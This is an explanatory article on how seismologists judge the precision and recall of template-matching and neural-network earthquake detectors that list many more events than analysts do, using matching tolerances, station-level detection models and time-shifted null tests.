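# Verifying superhuman AI detections when no human ground truth exists

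## How earthquakes are found and why machines now list far more than analysts

An earthquake catalog is a list of earthquakes with the time, place and magnitude of each. Monitoring agencies compile catalogs from networks of seismometers, and seismologists use them to map faults, follow aftershocks and estimate hazard. For a long time, analysts decided what went on the list by looking at the recordings, marking the waves, and accepting or rejecting each event. Automatic methods now search the same recordings and often list ten times as many earthquakes.

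Nobody has checked most of the additional events, and many are too faint for a person to tell whether they are real. Seismologists therefore have no ground truth for them, meaning no correct answers to compare with a detector's output. They have had to find other ways to work out how many of the new detections are real and how many real earthquakes are still missing. People who oversee AI systems face a related problem when a system gives answers that no person can check.

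### From ground shaking to a catalog entry

A seismometer records how the ground moves in three directions (up and down, north and south, east and west), commonly a hundred times a second. Of the two main kinds of wave an earthquake sends out, the P wave is faster and reaches the instrument first. The S wave follows, and the gap between them grows with distance from the earthquake. *A comprehensive suite of earthquake catalogues* (Chiaraluce, Michele and colleagues, 2022) gives the ratio of P-wave to S-wave speed in the Italian monitoring agency's routine model as 1.73. At that ratio, if P waves travel at 6 kilometres a second, each extra second of gap means the earthquake is about 8 kilometres farther away.

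Turning recordings into a catalog entry begins with picking, which means marking when a P or S wave arrives at one station. The marked time is a pick. Analysts pick by eye, choosing the point where the trace changes character, and they do not always agree. Zhu and Beroza (2018) note in *PhaseNet* that analysts may use different criteria, and that the same analyst's picks may differ from one time to another. Conventional software compares the average energy in a short window with the average in a longer one and marks an arrival where the ratio jumps. This works on a sharp P wave in quiet conditions but does badly on S waves, which arrive while the ground is still shaking from the P coda, the tail of scattered waves behind the P wave.

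The next step is to decide which picks at different stations belong to the same earthquake. A program that does this, called an associator, looks for a place and time of origin from which waves would have reached the stations at about the picked times. Liao and Lee (2026) note in *QuakeConsensus* that an associator can split one earthquake into several, merge two into one, put a real earthquake far from its true position, or assemble an event from picks that belong to no earthquake.

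A program then refines the first guess at the location by adjusting latitude, longitude, depth and origin time until the arrival times computed from a model of wave speeds in the rock match the picks as closely as possible. Solving for these four unknowns takes at least four picks, and more are better. The magnitude is calculated last, from the largest amplitude at each station, corrected for distance. The scale is logarithmic, so an earthquake one unit smaller moves the ground about a tenth as much.

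### What analysts leave out

At Italy's Istituto Nazionale di Geofisica e Vulcanologia (INGV), duty seismologists revise the picks within 30 minutes, throw out readings that do not fit and inspect every event by eye. This produces a routine catalog, which is a catalog an agency makes with conventional software and analyst review. Chiaraluce and colleagues explain that such catalogs generally underreport small events because the people making them concentrate on getting the larger ones right.

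The Southern California Earthquake Data Center's *SCSN Catalog Change History* records how analysts have cut back their review of earthquakes. Until April 2013, they tried to time every sharp pick and some of the unclear ones accurately. They then had to limit accurate timing to the nearest 5 to 10 stations because earthquakes and stations had increased but staffing had not. From January 2015, with less money and fewer people, they gave many events only a visual inspection and kept full manual analysis for events of magnitude 2.5 and above and those that failed the inspection. In September 2023, the 2019 Ridgecrest sequence was still largely unreviewed below magnitude 2.5. Analysts also sort through triggers, which are groups of picks that the real-time software could not combine into an event. In *Improving Automatic Post-Processing at the Southern California Seismic Network*, Tepp (2024)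 reports up to a few hundred triggers a week, about 10% of which become catalog entries.

More staff would not recover every missed earthquake. In Knowable Magazine's *AI is changing our understanding of earthquakes*, Leila Mizrahi of the Swiss Seismological Service gives two reasons why analysts miss events: "Either you don't see them by eye, or there's no time". Seismologist Zachary Ross points out in Science News Explores' *A million tiny quakes shook Southern California* that traffic, trains, construction and ocean waves all shake a seismometer about as much as a very small earthquake does.

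Earthquakes also mask one another when they occur in quick succession. Segou, Dervisi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Seismicity Monitoring in the Rapid Scientific Response*, found a three-hour stretch of the February 2025 unrest near Santorini in which half the gaps between successive events were shorter than about 11 seconds. At that rate, the waves from one earthquake are still arriving when the next begins.

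Analysts leave many wave arrivals unmarked even for earthquakes they list. For 300 earthquakes in Japan, the national agency's catalog held 13,765 P-wave arrival times from 1,246 stations. A neural network picked 97,998 from 782 of those stations, according to *Test-Time Augmentations and Quality Controls for Improving Regional Seismic Phase Picking*.

### How many small earthquakes there ought to be

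Seismologists have a strong reason to think that routine catalogs miss a lot. The Gutenberg-Richter law is an empirical regularity in earthquake sizes: each step down of one magnitude unit brings about ten times as many earthquakes. In symbols,

log₁₀ N = a − bM

where N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or larger, a depends on how active the region is, and b is close to 1. The law has no lower limit built into it, so any instrument network will have a large population of earthquakes just below what it can detect. (Seismologists also turn the law round and use it as a test of new detections.)

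The magnitude of completeness is the smallest magnitude above which a catalog is believed to contain nearly every earthquake. Below it, the catalog lists only some of them. If b is exactly 1, lowering this magnitude from 1.7 to 0.3 should multiply the number of earthquakes above it by 10^1.4, or about 25.

### Template matching

Template matching starts from an earthquake that somebody has already found. Two earthquakes close together on a fault send their waves through the same rock to the same station, so the two recordings have nearly the same shape even if one is far weaker. The program takes the recording of the known earthquake, slides it along the continuous data, and at every position t computes a correlation:

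C(t) = Σ wᵢxₜ₊ᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ² · Σ xₜ₊ᵢ²)

Here w is the template and x is the data, each with its average subtracted. C is 1 where the two shapes match exactly, even if their sizes differ, and near 0 where they are unrelated. The program usually then averages C over many stations and directions of motion, adjusting for differences in travel time, and reports a detection where the average rises far enough above its normal level.

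An idealised calculation shows why template matching can find earthquakes too weak for an eye to see. Suppose the template has 100 independent samples on each channel. Pure noise then gives correlations that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√100, or 0.1. An earthquake whose waves are a fifth as strong as the noise gives an expected correlation of about 0.2. That is two standard deviations above zero, a level that noise alone will pass thousands of times a day. Averaging over 30 channels reduces the scatter to 0.1/√30, or about 0.018, but leaves the earthquake's expected value at 0.2. The earthquake is now nearly eleven standard deviations above zero, although it would be invisible on each of the 30 traces. The calculation assumes that noise at different stations is unrelated, which is sometimes false, so the formula alone can't give the real false alarm rate.

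The largest application covers Southern California. *Searching for hidden earthquakes in Southern California* (Ross, Trugman and colleagues, 2019) used nearly 284,000 earthquakes that the regional network had listed between 2000 and 2017 as templates to search its continuous recordings for 2008 to 2017, running on 200 graphics processors. This raised the number of listed earthquakes for those ten years from nearly 180,000 to 1.81 million and cut the average time between them from about 1,753 seconds to 174. Ross and colleagues estimate that the new catalog is complete down to magnitude 0.3, compared with 1.7 before. The network's manually reviewed catalog, which goes back to 1932, had only recently passed one million events of all kinds when *Updates and Evaluations of the Southern California Regional Earthquake Catalog* (Tepp, Yu and colleagues, 2026) described it.

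The method depends heavily on the human list it starts from. A template generally matches well only with earthquakes within about 100 to 200 metres of it, so the method tends to miss earthquakes on parts of a fault where none are already listed. Ross and colleagues think this loss is negligible in their case because 17 years of templates cover the region thoroughly. They also require events to be at least 2 seconds apart, which avoids counting one earthquake twice but misses some that really did happen almost together.

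Such choices affect the total. *Detecting millions of earthquakes in southern California with template matching* (Ross, Hauksson and colleagues, 2018) presented a preliminary version a year earlier, with about 2.4 million earthquakes for the same ten years. The recordings were the same, so changes in the processing must have removed the roughly 600,000 events missing from the published version.

Template matching compares signals using a fixed formula, one line of algebra, and does not learn from examples, so it is not machine learning. Journalists sometimes blur this distinction. Knowable Magazine, for example, attributes the Southern California catalog to an AI algorithm. The distinction matters less for verification than one might expect. Template matching reported 1.6 million events that nobody has seen, and a transparent formula does not settle whether they are real any more than an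 opaque network would.

### Neural pickers

The programs that make picks, called pickers, are now generally neural networks. Zhu and Beroza built PhaseNet, one of the most common, from 779,514 recordings of Northern California earthquakes on which analysts had marked both the P and the S arrival, using 623,054 of them for training. For every sample of a three-component recording, the network outputs three probabilities that add up to 1: that a P wave arrives there, that an S wave does, or that there is only noise. Training brings these probabilities as close as possible to the analysts' picks, each represented as a narrow bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 second to allow for small errors by the analyst. In use, a peak above 0.5 in the P or S probability counts as a pick.

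EQTransformer, another widely used picker, also estimates the probability that an earthquake is in progress. It was trained on 1.2 million human-labelled segments of seismic recordings from around the world, according to Understanding AI's *How AI is shaking up the study of earthquakes*. In *Earthquake transformer*, Mousavi, Ellsworth and colleagues (2020) applied it to five weeks of Japanese recordings and located twice as many earthquakes as had been located before, using less than a third of the stations.

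So a neural picker, too, starts from earthquakes that people found. Because it learns what arrivals look like in general, rather than matching one particular waveform as a template does, it can work on faults where no one has recorded an earthquake.

A program trained on analysts' picks can find earthquakes the analysts missed for several reasons. PhaseNet rescales every trace to the same overall size, so a weak earthquake at a quiet station looks much like a strong one at a noisy station. Zhu and Beroza deliberately included many noisy recordings in the training data. An analyst who has already located an earthquake from stations with clear signals knows roughly when the waves should reach stations with faint ones, so some of the labels on faint traces probably draw on information that the trace alone would not have given. The network also runs on every station at every hour, which no analyst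 does. The associator then checks doubtful picks, keeping each one only if picks at other stations fit the same source.

The gain is largest for S waves. *Variability in Performance of a Machine-Learning Seismicity Catalog* (2026) compares routine and machine picks in Central Italy. At one station, the routine catalog has 12,163 S picks and the machine catalog has 47,888. That station has an even chance of contributing an S pick for a magnitude 1.0 earthquake 14 kilometres away in the routine catalog, and 64 kilometres away in the machine catalog. According to the study, conventional picking needs a sudden onset, which depends on high frequencies that rock absorbs quickly, whereas the neural network also uses lower frequencies that travel farther. That would let it detect S waves hidden in the P coda.

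The standard example of a catalog built this way covers central Italy, where a sequence of damaging earthquakes began near Amatrice in August 2016. Tan, Waldhauser and colleagues (2021), in *Machine-Learning-Based High-Resolution Earthquake Catalog Reveals How Complex Fault Structures Were Activated*, ran PhaseNet over a year of recordings from a network that settled at 139 stations. They used a program called REAL to associate the picks, located the events, and then relocated those with at least four P picks and seven picks in all. The published data contain 900,050 or 900,058 earthquakes, depending on the count, compared with 82,356 in the routine catalog.

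That eleven-to-one ratio reflects differences in stations and dates as well as the picker. Tan and colleagues had recordings from temporary stations that the routine catalog did not use, and according to Chiaraluce and colleagues, the routine catalog ends in January 2018, five months after the machine catalog. *Variability in Performance of a Machine-Learning Seismicity Catalog* removes the first difference by comparing the two catalogs on the same stations. Completeness still improves by about one magnitude unit, so most of the gain seems to come from the picking.

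Estimates of how complete the new catalog is depend on the method used. Tan and colleagues look for the magnitude above which the Gutenberg-Richter law fits 95% of the data. Chiaraluce and colleagues give two other estimates. One adds 0.2 to the magnitude with the most events, and the other uses a cut-off above which the magnitudes pass a strict statistical test of the law. *Variability in Performance of a Machine-Learning Seismicity Catalog* uses the smallest magnitude that at least eight stations would detect with 99.999% probability.

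| Method | Routine catalog | Machine catalog | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to 95% of the data | 2.3 | 0.3 | Tan and colleagues |
| Most common magnitude plus 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | Chiaraluce and colleagues |
| Strict test of the law | 2.80 | 2.56 | Chiaraluce and colleagues |
| Eight stations detect, P waves, median over the region | 1.6 | 0.5 | *Variability in Performance of a Machine-Learning Seismicity Catalog* |

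Almost none of the improvement remains under the strict test, partly because the local magnitude scale behaves differently for small earthquakes, which bends the curve whether or not events are missing. Completeness also varies with the time of day. In the later months of the Italian catalog, Tan and colleagues found about 50% more events around midnight than around noon, and they infer that the smallest detections are close to the level of everyday human noise.

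### An extra event may be a discovery or an error

Two numbers describe how good a detector is. Precision is the share of listed detections that are real, and recall is the share of real events that are listed:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + missed events)

A false positive is a listed detection that is not a real event, or not the event it is said to be. Calculating precision and recall requires ground truth, and Zhu and Beroza used analysts' picks for this when they tested PhaseNet. They counted one of the network's picks as correct if it fell within 0.1 second of the analyst's. Precision was 0.939 for P waves and 0.853 for S waves, and recall was 0.857 and 0.755. In some of the disagreements they examined, the network's pick looked more reasonable than the analyst's but was still scored as an error.

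With whole catalogs the trouble is far greater. The Southern California template-matching catalog contains the entire routine catalog for its period, as the Southern California Earthquake Data Center's *The QTM Seismicity Catalog* states. Take the analysts' 180,000 earthquakes as the complete truth, and 1.63 million entries become false positives and precision is 10%. Take every extra entry as real, and precision is 100%. The analysts' list is equally compatible with both figures and with everything in between. It gives no help with recall either. Measured against the routine catalog recall is perfect by construction, and measured against all the earthquakes that actually happened it has an unknown denominator. (In Central Italy even the first kind of recall falls short, since the machine catalog lacks some earthquakes that the analysts had.)

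Liao and Lee note that an event missing from the analysts' catalog may be a small earthquake the analysts did not locate, or it may be false. Some of the extra events are certainly false, and *Toward Trustworthy Earthquake Catalogs in the Era of Automated Detection* (2025) treats false detections and wrongly associated arrivals as inevitable in automatic processing. This makes the completeness figures uncertain too. The eight-station estimate, for instance, assumes that every detection in both catalogs is correct. According to the study, chance picks would make the machine catalog look more sensitive than it is.

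Errors can also carry over from one method to the next. At Santorini, Segou and colleagues ran PhaseNet and an associator, then used the resulting events as templates. The count rose from 8 to 16 in one 210-second window, and the catalog for the whole crisis grew from around 4,000 earthquakes to 80,000. Much of that increase is plausible, because template matching recovers overlapping events that pickers handle poorly. But the templates were themselves machine detections, and a template that was actually a burst of noise could match more noise of the same shape.

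Human catalogs are becoming less separate from machine ones. Southern California's network switched to PhaseNet in November 2023 for reprocessing events below magnitude 3. When an analyst reviews an event that PhaseNet has already picked, the analyst's arrival times are no longer independent of PhaseNet's. Zhou, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an AI-Enhanced Near-Real-Time Earthquake Cataloging System*, still describe the use of AI in routine network operations as limited, and they are building a system to extend it.

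The extra events are of two kinds, which call for different treatment. Some went unlisted only because nobody had time. An analyst shown the traces from the nearest stations can see their P and S waves, and so can still supply the ground truth, one event at a time. Others have no recognisable arrival on any single trace. The evidence for them exists only in an average over many channels, or in a set of weak picks that fit one source, so an analyst looking at the recordings has no basis for judging whether the event is real. The boundary is blurred, because filtering or a closer station can make a hidden arrival visible. The catalogs also don't record which kind each event is. The Italian machine catalog gives each event's position, error estimates, magnitude and the number of stations used to calculate that magnitude, but not whether a person could have seen it.

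## Comparing a machine catalog with the earthquakes analysts already knew

The most direct way to check a machine catalog is to see whether it contains the earthquakes analysts already found. A program pairs each earthquake on the analysts' list with a machine entry that is close enough in time and place, if there is one. Each entry can belong to only one pair, so if the associator has split one earthquake into two entries, one counts as a match and the other as an extra event. Recall on known events is the number of pairs divided by the number of earthquakes on the analysts' list.

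### Choosing a tolerance

Two catalogs rarely give exactly the same time and place for an earthquake, because they use different stations and different models of wave speed. Researchers matching the two must choose how large a difference to accept, and their choices vary. Liao and Lee accept 2 seconds and 20 kilometres, and *Toward Trustworthy Earthquake Catalogs in the Era of Automated Detection* uses 3 seconds and 20 kilometres. Jie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Deep-Learning-Based Catalog of Background Seismicity and Aftershocks*, allow 15 seconds but also require most of the event's picks to match the analysts' picks to within 3 seconds.

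A tolerance that is too tight makes a good detector appear to miss earthquakes it found. If the origin times in two catalogs differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, a 2-second tolerance would pair 82% of the earthquakes that both catalogs contain, and a 3-second tolerance would pair 95%. Locations can also differ widely. *Enhanced Regional Earthquake Catalog With Alaska Amphibious Community Seismic Experiment Data*, by Ruppert, Barcheck and Abers, reports that one cluster of aftershocks moved southeast by 11.6 kilometres on average when analysts added recordings from temporary stations, many of them on the ocean floor, to Alaska's existing catalog. Analysts had reviewed these earthquakes both times, yet a 10-kilometre tolerance would count many of them as missed.

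A tolerance that is too loose produces chance matches, and the risk grows with the number of events the machine lists. The machine catalog for Central Italy averages one event every 35 seconds. If those events fell at random times, about 58% of arbitrary moments would have one within 15 seconds, and 16% would have one within 3 seconds. Requiring events to be close in space as well lowers these figures, but aftershocks raise them because they cluster in both time and space. The Alaska catalog that Jie and colleagues built averages one event every 20 minutes, so their 15-second allowance would produce a chance match only about 2.5% of the time, even with no other matching conditions. Analysts can estimate how many matches are due to chance by shifting one catalog by an hour and matching again, since any pairs that remain are accidental.

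The choice of time tolerance also affects scores for individual picks. PhaseNet's recall for P waves was 0.857 when picks had to fall within 0.1 second of the analyst's. Jie and colleagues used a descendant of PhaseNet, allowed 3 seconds, and reported 0.97. Because the tolerances differ, readers can tell very little from these two numbers about which picker is better.

### What recall on known events leaves open

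Suppose a machine lists 10,000 events, analysts listed 1,000, and 900 match. Recall on the known earthquakes is 90%, with a sampling error of about 2 percentage points either way. Precision is far less certain because the other 9,100 entries match nothing on the analysts' list. It is 9% if all of those entries are false, about 55% if half are real, and 100% if all are real.

The Alaska catalog is a real case with similar proportions. Between May 2018 and August 2019, analysts listed 7,242 earthquakes on and around the Alaska Peninsula, and the machine listed 34,834. The two lists shared 6,845, so recall was 0.95. Jie and colleagues also report a precision of 0.20, which counts all 27,989 unmatched machine detections as false positives. They evidently don't believe most of these are false, since they use the catalog to map faults. The 0.20 is a lower limit on precision and would be better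 labelled as one.

Before quality control, the catalog had 43,719 entries, of which 7,153 matched. The program then relocated the events and discarded the poorly located ones, which removed 4% of the matched events and 23% of the unmatched ones. This difference would be expected if many of the unmatched events were false, but also if they were small real earthquakes, which reach fewer stations and are harder to locate.

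*Machine-learning enhanced earthquake catalog for the Alaska Amphibious Community Seismic Experiment (AACSE)* describes a second machine catalog that covers much the same area and months. It includes 6,834 events from the analysts and adds 14,300 found with EQTransformer, which was retrained on local recordings. Recall on the analysts' events is perfect because the catalog includes them by design. The first catalog has about 28,000 extra events. Part of the gap may come from differences in stations and in the minimum number of picks, but comparing each catalog with the analysts' list can't show which total is closer to the true number.

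Nor does the 90% in the example apply to earthquakes that nobody had listed. Analysts list an earthquake because it was large, or close to a station, or happened at a quiet moment, and the same conditions make it easy for a machine. Take a region with 100 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more, 900 between 1 and 2, and 9,000 between 0 and 1, as the Gutenberg-Richter law would predict. Let the machine find 95% of the first group, 50% of the second and 5% of the third. The analysts have listed all 100 of the largest and the 20 clearest of the next group, and the machine finds all 20 of those. Its recall on the known earthquakes is 115 out of 120, or 96%. Its recall on all 10,000 is 10%. (Seismologists can also try to estimate how many earthquakes both lists missed from how far the lists overlap, but that takes further assumptions.)

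The comparison can therefore show that a detector misses earthquakes it should find, as several have, but it can't confirm that the new detections are real.

### Known earthquakes that machines missed

Aguilar Suarez and Beroza (2025) compared the picks behind machine catalogs with those behind the US Geological Survey's comprehensive catalog. Deep-learning models missed about 10% of the arrivals, so machine catalogs missed up to 10% of the earthquakes in routine catalogs. These figures come from a separate manuscript that the two were still preparing. Their published paper, *Pervasive Label Errors in Seismological Machine Learning Datasets*, is mainly about errors in the human labels and gives the figures without breaking them down by region or magnitude.

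A picker that misses a tenth of the arrivals won't necessarily miss as many as a tenth of the earthquakes. Suppose a catalog requires ten picks per event, as the Alaska one does, and the picker misses one arrival in ten at random. An earthquake with 20 usable arrivals would almost never fall below the minimum, but one with 12 would about 11% of the time. So if the loss of known earthquakes approaches 10%, either a large share of them have barely enough arrivals, or the picker's misses are concentrated in particular earthquakes. The second possibility is more troubling because adding stations would not fix it.

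A machine catalog can miss known earthquakes mainly because of the steps after picking. When Jie and colleagues ran the analysts' own picks through their associator and location program, 275 of the 7,242 known earthquakes were still missing, compared with 397 when they used the neural picker. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the later steps. They attribute it to events with fewer than ten picks, uncertain locations, and the analysts' use of stations outside the study area, which their own workflow left out. This test is useful when recall is disappointing, since a better picker would not have recovered most of those earthquakes.

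Machine detection can miss larger earthquakes too. In *Toward Trustworthy Earthquake Catalogs in the Era of Automated Detection*, recall is 0.882 for all events and 0.857 for those of magnitude 3 and above. Noel and West (2023) report a more serious failure in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Assisted Earthquake Phase Detection Performance*, a comparison made at the Alaska Earthquake Center. They set out to run EQTransformer, without local training, in parts of Alaska chosen to range from easy to hard. In the north-west, stations surround the earthquakes and noise is low. Along the Aleutian Islands and around Yakutat and Icy Bay, station coverage is poor, and volcanoes and glaciers produce signals of their own. They wanted the program to at least reproduce the center's real-time automatic catalog.

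In all four regions covered by *Machine Learning Earthquake Catalog Performance for Characteristic Alaska Settings* (Noel, West and Ruppert, 2024), the machine catalog matched the analyst-reviewed catalog better than the real-time catalog did. This is a good result because analysts at the center generally start from conventional automatic detections, which should give the real-time catalog an advantage. But the machine catalogs also had faults that varied by region, from labelling other signals as earthquakes to missing large earthquakes that people had felt. A monitoring agency could hardly accept missing such earthquakes, even if the catalog performed well on average.

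Noel and colleagues also handled the unmatched events more carefully than most. They inspected each one, labelled it as an earthquake or some other signal, and then checked whether the confirmed earthquakes met the center's own minimum standard for listing. Without that check, a real earthquake too small for the center to list would look like an analyst's mistake.

Catalog totals alone do not show how many of the known earthquakes a machine found. In *Building a year-long seismic catalog using machine learning in British Columbia*, Rojas Parra, Eaton and Swinscoe (2024) ran PhaseNet on recordings from 2022 in an oil and gas production area. They found 216 earthquakes, while the provincial energy regulator had listed 677. Some of the 216 were not on the regulator's list, so recall was lower than the 32% the totals suggest. The comparison was also uneven, because the regulator used its full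 network while the test used only six stations. The test also required at least three P picks and three S picks for each event, so an earthquake had to produce clear arrivals across much of that small network.

Rojas Parra and colleagues tried to match events in the two catalogs to within seconds and could not, so they compared daily counts instead. The counts rose together in April and May and again in September and October, which suggests that both catalogs include the same bursts of activity. This is weak evidence about individual events, though, because the counts can rise and fall together even if the catalogs share few earthquakes.

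### Estimating detection station by station

A single recall figure averages over earthquakes of every size and distance. *Variability in Performance of a Machine-Learning Seismicity Catalog* (2026) instead estimates how the chance of detection depends on both, for the routine and machine catalogs of Central Italy. For each station, it goes through every event in a catalog and notes whether that station contributed a P pick, then does the same for S picks. It then fits a logistic curve, which turns any combination of inputs into a probability between 0 and 1:

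p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(α + βM + γL + ηML)])

Here M is the earthquake's magnitude minus the smallest magnitude in the catalog, and L is the distance from the earthquake to the station. Each combination of station and wave type has its own fitted values of α, β, γ and η. The last term lets the effect of distance depend on magnitude. Earlier work sorted events into boxes by magnitude and distance and counted the detections in each, which gives erratic results where a box holds few events.

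At one station, an earthquake 50 kilometres away has an even chance of producing a P pick at magnitude 1.69 in the routine catalog and at magnitude 0.82 in the machine catalog. The machine's probability rises from 1% to 99% over 1.84 magnitude units. At that distance, routine picking catches the P wave from about half of magnitude 1.7 earthquakes. The figures imply that the neural picker catches it from about 99% of them, but from only about 7% of magnitude 0.3 earthquakes. A test that used only earthquakes from the routine catalog would mostly show detection rates near 99%.

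The method then combines the stations by calculating, for each point on the map and each magnitude, the probability that at least eight stations detect the earthquake. It does this by adding up the probabilities of every combination with fewer than eight detections and subtracting the total from 1. The completeness at that point is the smallest magnitude for which the probability reaches 99.999%. This threshold is demanding, because 20 stations that each have a 50% chance of detecting the earthquake give only an 87% probability of eight or more detections. To reach 99.999%, each station would need a chance of about 81%.

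For P waves, the median completeness magnitude drops from 1.6 to 0.5, but the improvement is uneven. Completeness improves everywhere on the map, with the largest gains where stations are densest, but it improves by more than one magnitude unit over only 41% of the area. The machine catalog's completeness magnitude ranges from 0.2 to 1.4, so using 0.5 everywhere would treat the catalog as complete in some places where it misses many earthquakes.

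Sensitivity also varies more between stations with the neural picker. The magnitude at which a station has an even chance of picking a P wave from 50 kilometres away has a standard deviation of 0.65 across stations, compared with 0.45 in the routine catalog. Noise, local geology and the shape of the recorded waves may all contribute. According to the study, this variation suggests that retraining the picker for particular stations or regions could improve it further.

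The method assumes the catalog's own events are real, and it also never counts an earthquake missing from the catalog as a failure. Suppose ten stations each have a 30% chance of picking a certain kind of tiny earthquake, and a catalog lists an event only if at least four of them do. About 65% of these earthquakes would go unlisted. The average station would have picked 46% of the listed ones, so the method would estimate its chance of detection as 46% rather than the true 30%. The bias is worst for the smallest earthquakes, whose detection rates people most want to know.

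The calculation also assumes that, for a given magnitude and distance, stations succeed or fail independently. But while waves from a large earthquake are passing through the network, they can hide the next earthquake at many stations at once. Matching the catalog against known earthquakes gives a rough check on the calculation. If the network had a 99.999% chance of detecting each earthquake above its completeness level, the catalog should be missing almost none of the known earthquakes above that level. The Italian machine catalog lacks some of the analysts' earthquakes, and Aguilar Suarez and Beroza report losses of up to 10% in machine catalogs, so the 99.999% seems to be a product of the model's assumptions.

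### Regions and instruments unlike the training data

Seismologists often download a picker trained by someone else and run it on a new region. In *Which picker fits my data?*, Münchmeyer, Woollam and colleagues (2021) measured how well this works by training six neural networks on each of several datasets and testing them on the others. Networks performed only slightly worse in a new region, as long as both datasets held earthquakes at similar distances. They failed when moved from regional earthquakes to ones thousands of kilometres away, whose waves have lower frequencies. On one dataset of distant earthquakes, networks trained on it had detection scores of 0.85 to 0.99, where 0.5 is random guessing. No network trained on regional earthquakes scored above 0.75.

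The same benchmark shows how a good match with human labels can be misleading. In one dataset, the labelled arrival was always at the same position in the 60-second recording. EQTransformer processes the whole recording at once, so it could score extremely well by giving that position every time. Münchmeyer and colleagues noticed this and set the result aside.

The loss was large in Alaska. Ruppert and colleagues ran EQTransformer on 14 months of continuous recordings from 51 land stations and 55 on the ocean floor. It found 59% of the analysts' P picks and 63% of their S picks, compared with 99% and 96% on its own test set. Its training data contained no ocean-floor recordings and few earthquakes deeper than 50 kilometres, and about 60% came from the lower 48 US states outside the Cascadia subduction zone. Recall depended much more on distance from the earthquake than on whether a station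 was on land or the ocean floor. The program found 79% of P picks within 100 kilometres and 29% beyond 250 kilometres. At a given distance, recall was similar on land and at sea, except on the outer rise, the stretch of seafloor beyond the trench.

These two results probably disagree partly because the tests differed. Münchmeyer and colleagues used short windows cut from labelled datasets and chose each network's detection threshold using labelled examples from the new dataset. Ruppert and colleagues used continuous recordings and a fixed threshold of 0.3, which is closer to how people would use a picker in a place with few labels. They did not calculate precision, because it was too difficult to work out how many of the tens of thousands of picks were false.

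Other results are just as mixed. *AI improves earthquake detection* (Sidik, 2026) describes research in which S-wave detection transferred poorly but P-wave detection transferred well, a contrast that doesn't appear in the Alaska figures. *Reassessing the North Texas Earthquake Catalog Using Machine Learning* (DeShon and Seldon, 2025) reports that in the Fort Worth area, EQTransformer detected poorly on accelerometers, which are designed for strong shaking, while PhaseNet gave better results on ordinary velocity sensors. *Using Machine Learning for Near Real-time Monitoring in Utah and Yellowstone* (Baker, Armstrong and Pankow, 2025) reports no clear benefit from a machine-learning system in Utah, but in Yellowstone the same system vastly outperformed the routine one on swarms of small earthquakes.

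Local training seems to help a great deal. Jie and colleagues compared three pickers on two months of Alaska recordings, using the same associator and location program for each. A network trained on Alaska data recovered 98% of the analysts' earthquakes. EQTransformer, trained on recordings from around the world, recovered 81%, and a network trained in the Tonga subduction zone recovered 67%. The size of the advantage is uncertain, however, because the two months fall within the period of the catalog that supplied the Alaska network's training examples, which may have included many of the same earthquakes.

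The Tonga network found fewer of the known earthquakes than EQTransformer, but Jie and colleagues judged it clearly better because EQTransformer produced large numbers of false picks and events.

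## Measuring false alarms with data whose answer is known

Matching a catalog against known earthquakes leaves the new detections unchecked. Seismologists can learn more by running the detector on altered data. In a null test, they alter a recording so that it cannot contain a true event, which makes every detection a false alarm. In a planted-event test, they add known earthquakes to real noise and count how many the detector finds.

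A null test can narrow the possible range of precision. In the earlier example of a detector that listed 10,000 events, precision could be anything from 9% to 100%. Suppose the same detector, with the same settings, reports 400 events on an altered recording of the same length. Then about 400 of the original 10,000 are probably false too, which would make precision about 96%.

This works only if the altered data trigger false alarms as often as the real data do. A null test therefore has to remove true events but preserve whatever causes false alarms, such as passing trucks, instrument glitches and waves from unrelated earthquakes. If it removes some of those causes too, the count of false alarms will be too low and the catalog will seem more reliable than it is.

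### Shifting records in time

Waves from an earthquake reach neighbouring stations within seconds of each other, while a truck usually shakes only one station. To measure false alarms, a researcher shifts one station's record by, say, ten minutes relative to another's and runs the detector on the misaligned pair. Waves from the same earthquake no longer line up, so any event the detector reports combines unrelated signals. Each record keeps its own bursts, glitches and noisy hours. Repeating this with many shifts produces a large sample of false alarms from the same data.

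Each shift has to be longer than the largest difference in travel time between the stations, or true events will still be detectable in the shifted data. Signals from the same event at one station should also move together, which is why Liao and Lee kept P and S pairs intact when they shifted picks to build a benchmark for Taiwan.

Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2026), in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection*, worked out when this method is statistically sound. They start with a score, Ψₜ, for how strongly two correctly aligned records suggest an event at time t. They then calculate the score Ψᵢⱼ for every other pairing, combining the first record at time i with the second at time j. For records of T samples and a scoring window that extends Δ samples beyond its start, the p-value is

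pₜ = (number of pairings with Ψᵢⱼ ≥ Ψₜ) / (T − Δ)²

The p-value is the share of shifted pairings that score at least as high as the real one. If a record has 1,000 possible times, there are a million pairings. If 20 of them score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 0.00002.

When there is no true event, a p-value should fall below 0.01 no more than 1% of the time. Liang and colleagues prove a weaker version of this under two assumptions. The two records must be independent of each other, and each must be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. A record may still depend strongly on its own past. The chance of a p-value at or below α is then at most α/m, where

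m = (min(t, T − Δ + 1 − t) / (T − Δ))²

In the middle of a record, m is about 1/4, so the chance is at most 4α. A tenth of the way from either end, the limit rises to 100α, and at the end the limit is useless. Liang and colleagues show that the factor of 4 can occur for some kinds of data, but they often expect a rate close to α in practice.

Scanning a long record means testing many moments, and some will look significant by chance. Suppose a researcher tests every second in the middle half of a day, which is 43,200 moments. Even with perfectly behaved p-values, about 430 would fall below 0.01 if there were no earthquake. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the acceptable overall risk by the number of tests. For a 5% risk of even one false alarm, each p-value would have to be below 0.05/43,200, or about 0.0000012. The factor 1/m averages 8 over the middle half of the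 record, so a researcher who wants the proven guarantee must also divide this threshold by 8. A day of one-second samples gives 7.5 billion pairings, which is enough to measure p-values that small.

An aftershock sequence is not stationary, because it is intense at first and then dies away. Suppose two stations each record 360 arrivals in the first hour after a large earthquake and 36 an hour for the rest of the day, and that no aftershock produces arrivals at both. In the first hour, about 72 pairs of arrivals would fall within a second of each other by chance. Shifting the records by random amounts over the whole day mostly pairs busy periods with quiet ones, and gives an estimate of only 1.4 such pairs an hour. A researcher who relied on that estimate would count about 70 of the first hour's chance pairs as real detections.

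Shifts of a few minutes would help, since activity changes little in that time. But this restriction leaves fewer possible shifts, which limits how small a p-value the researcher can measure.

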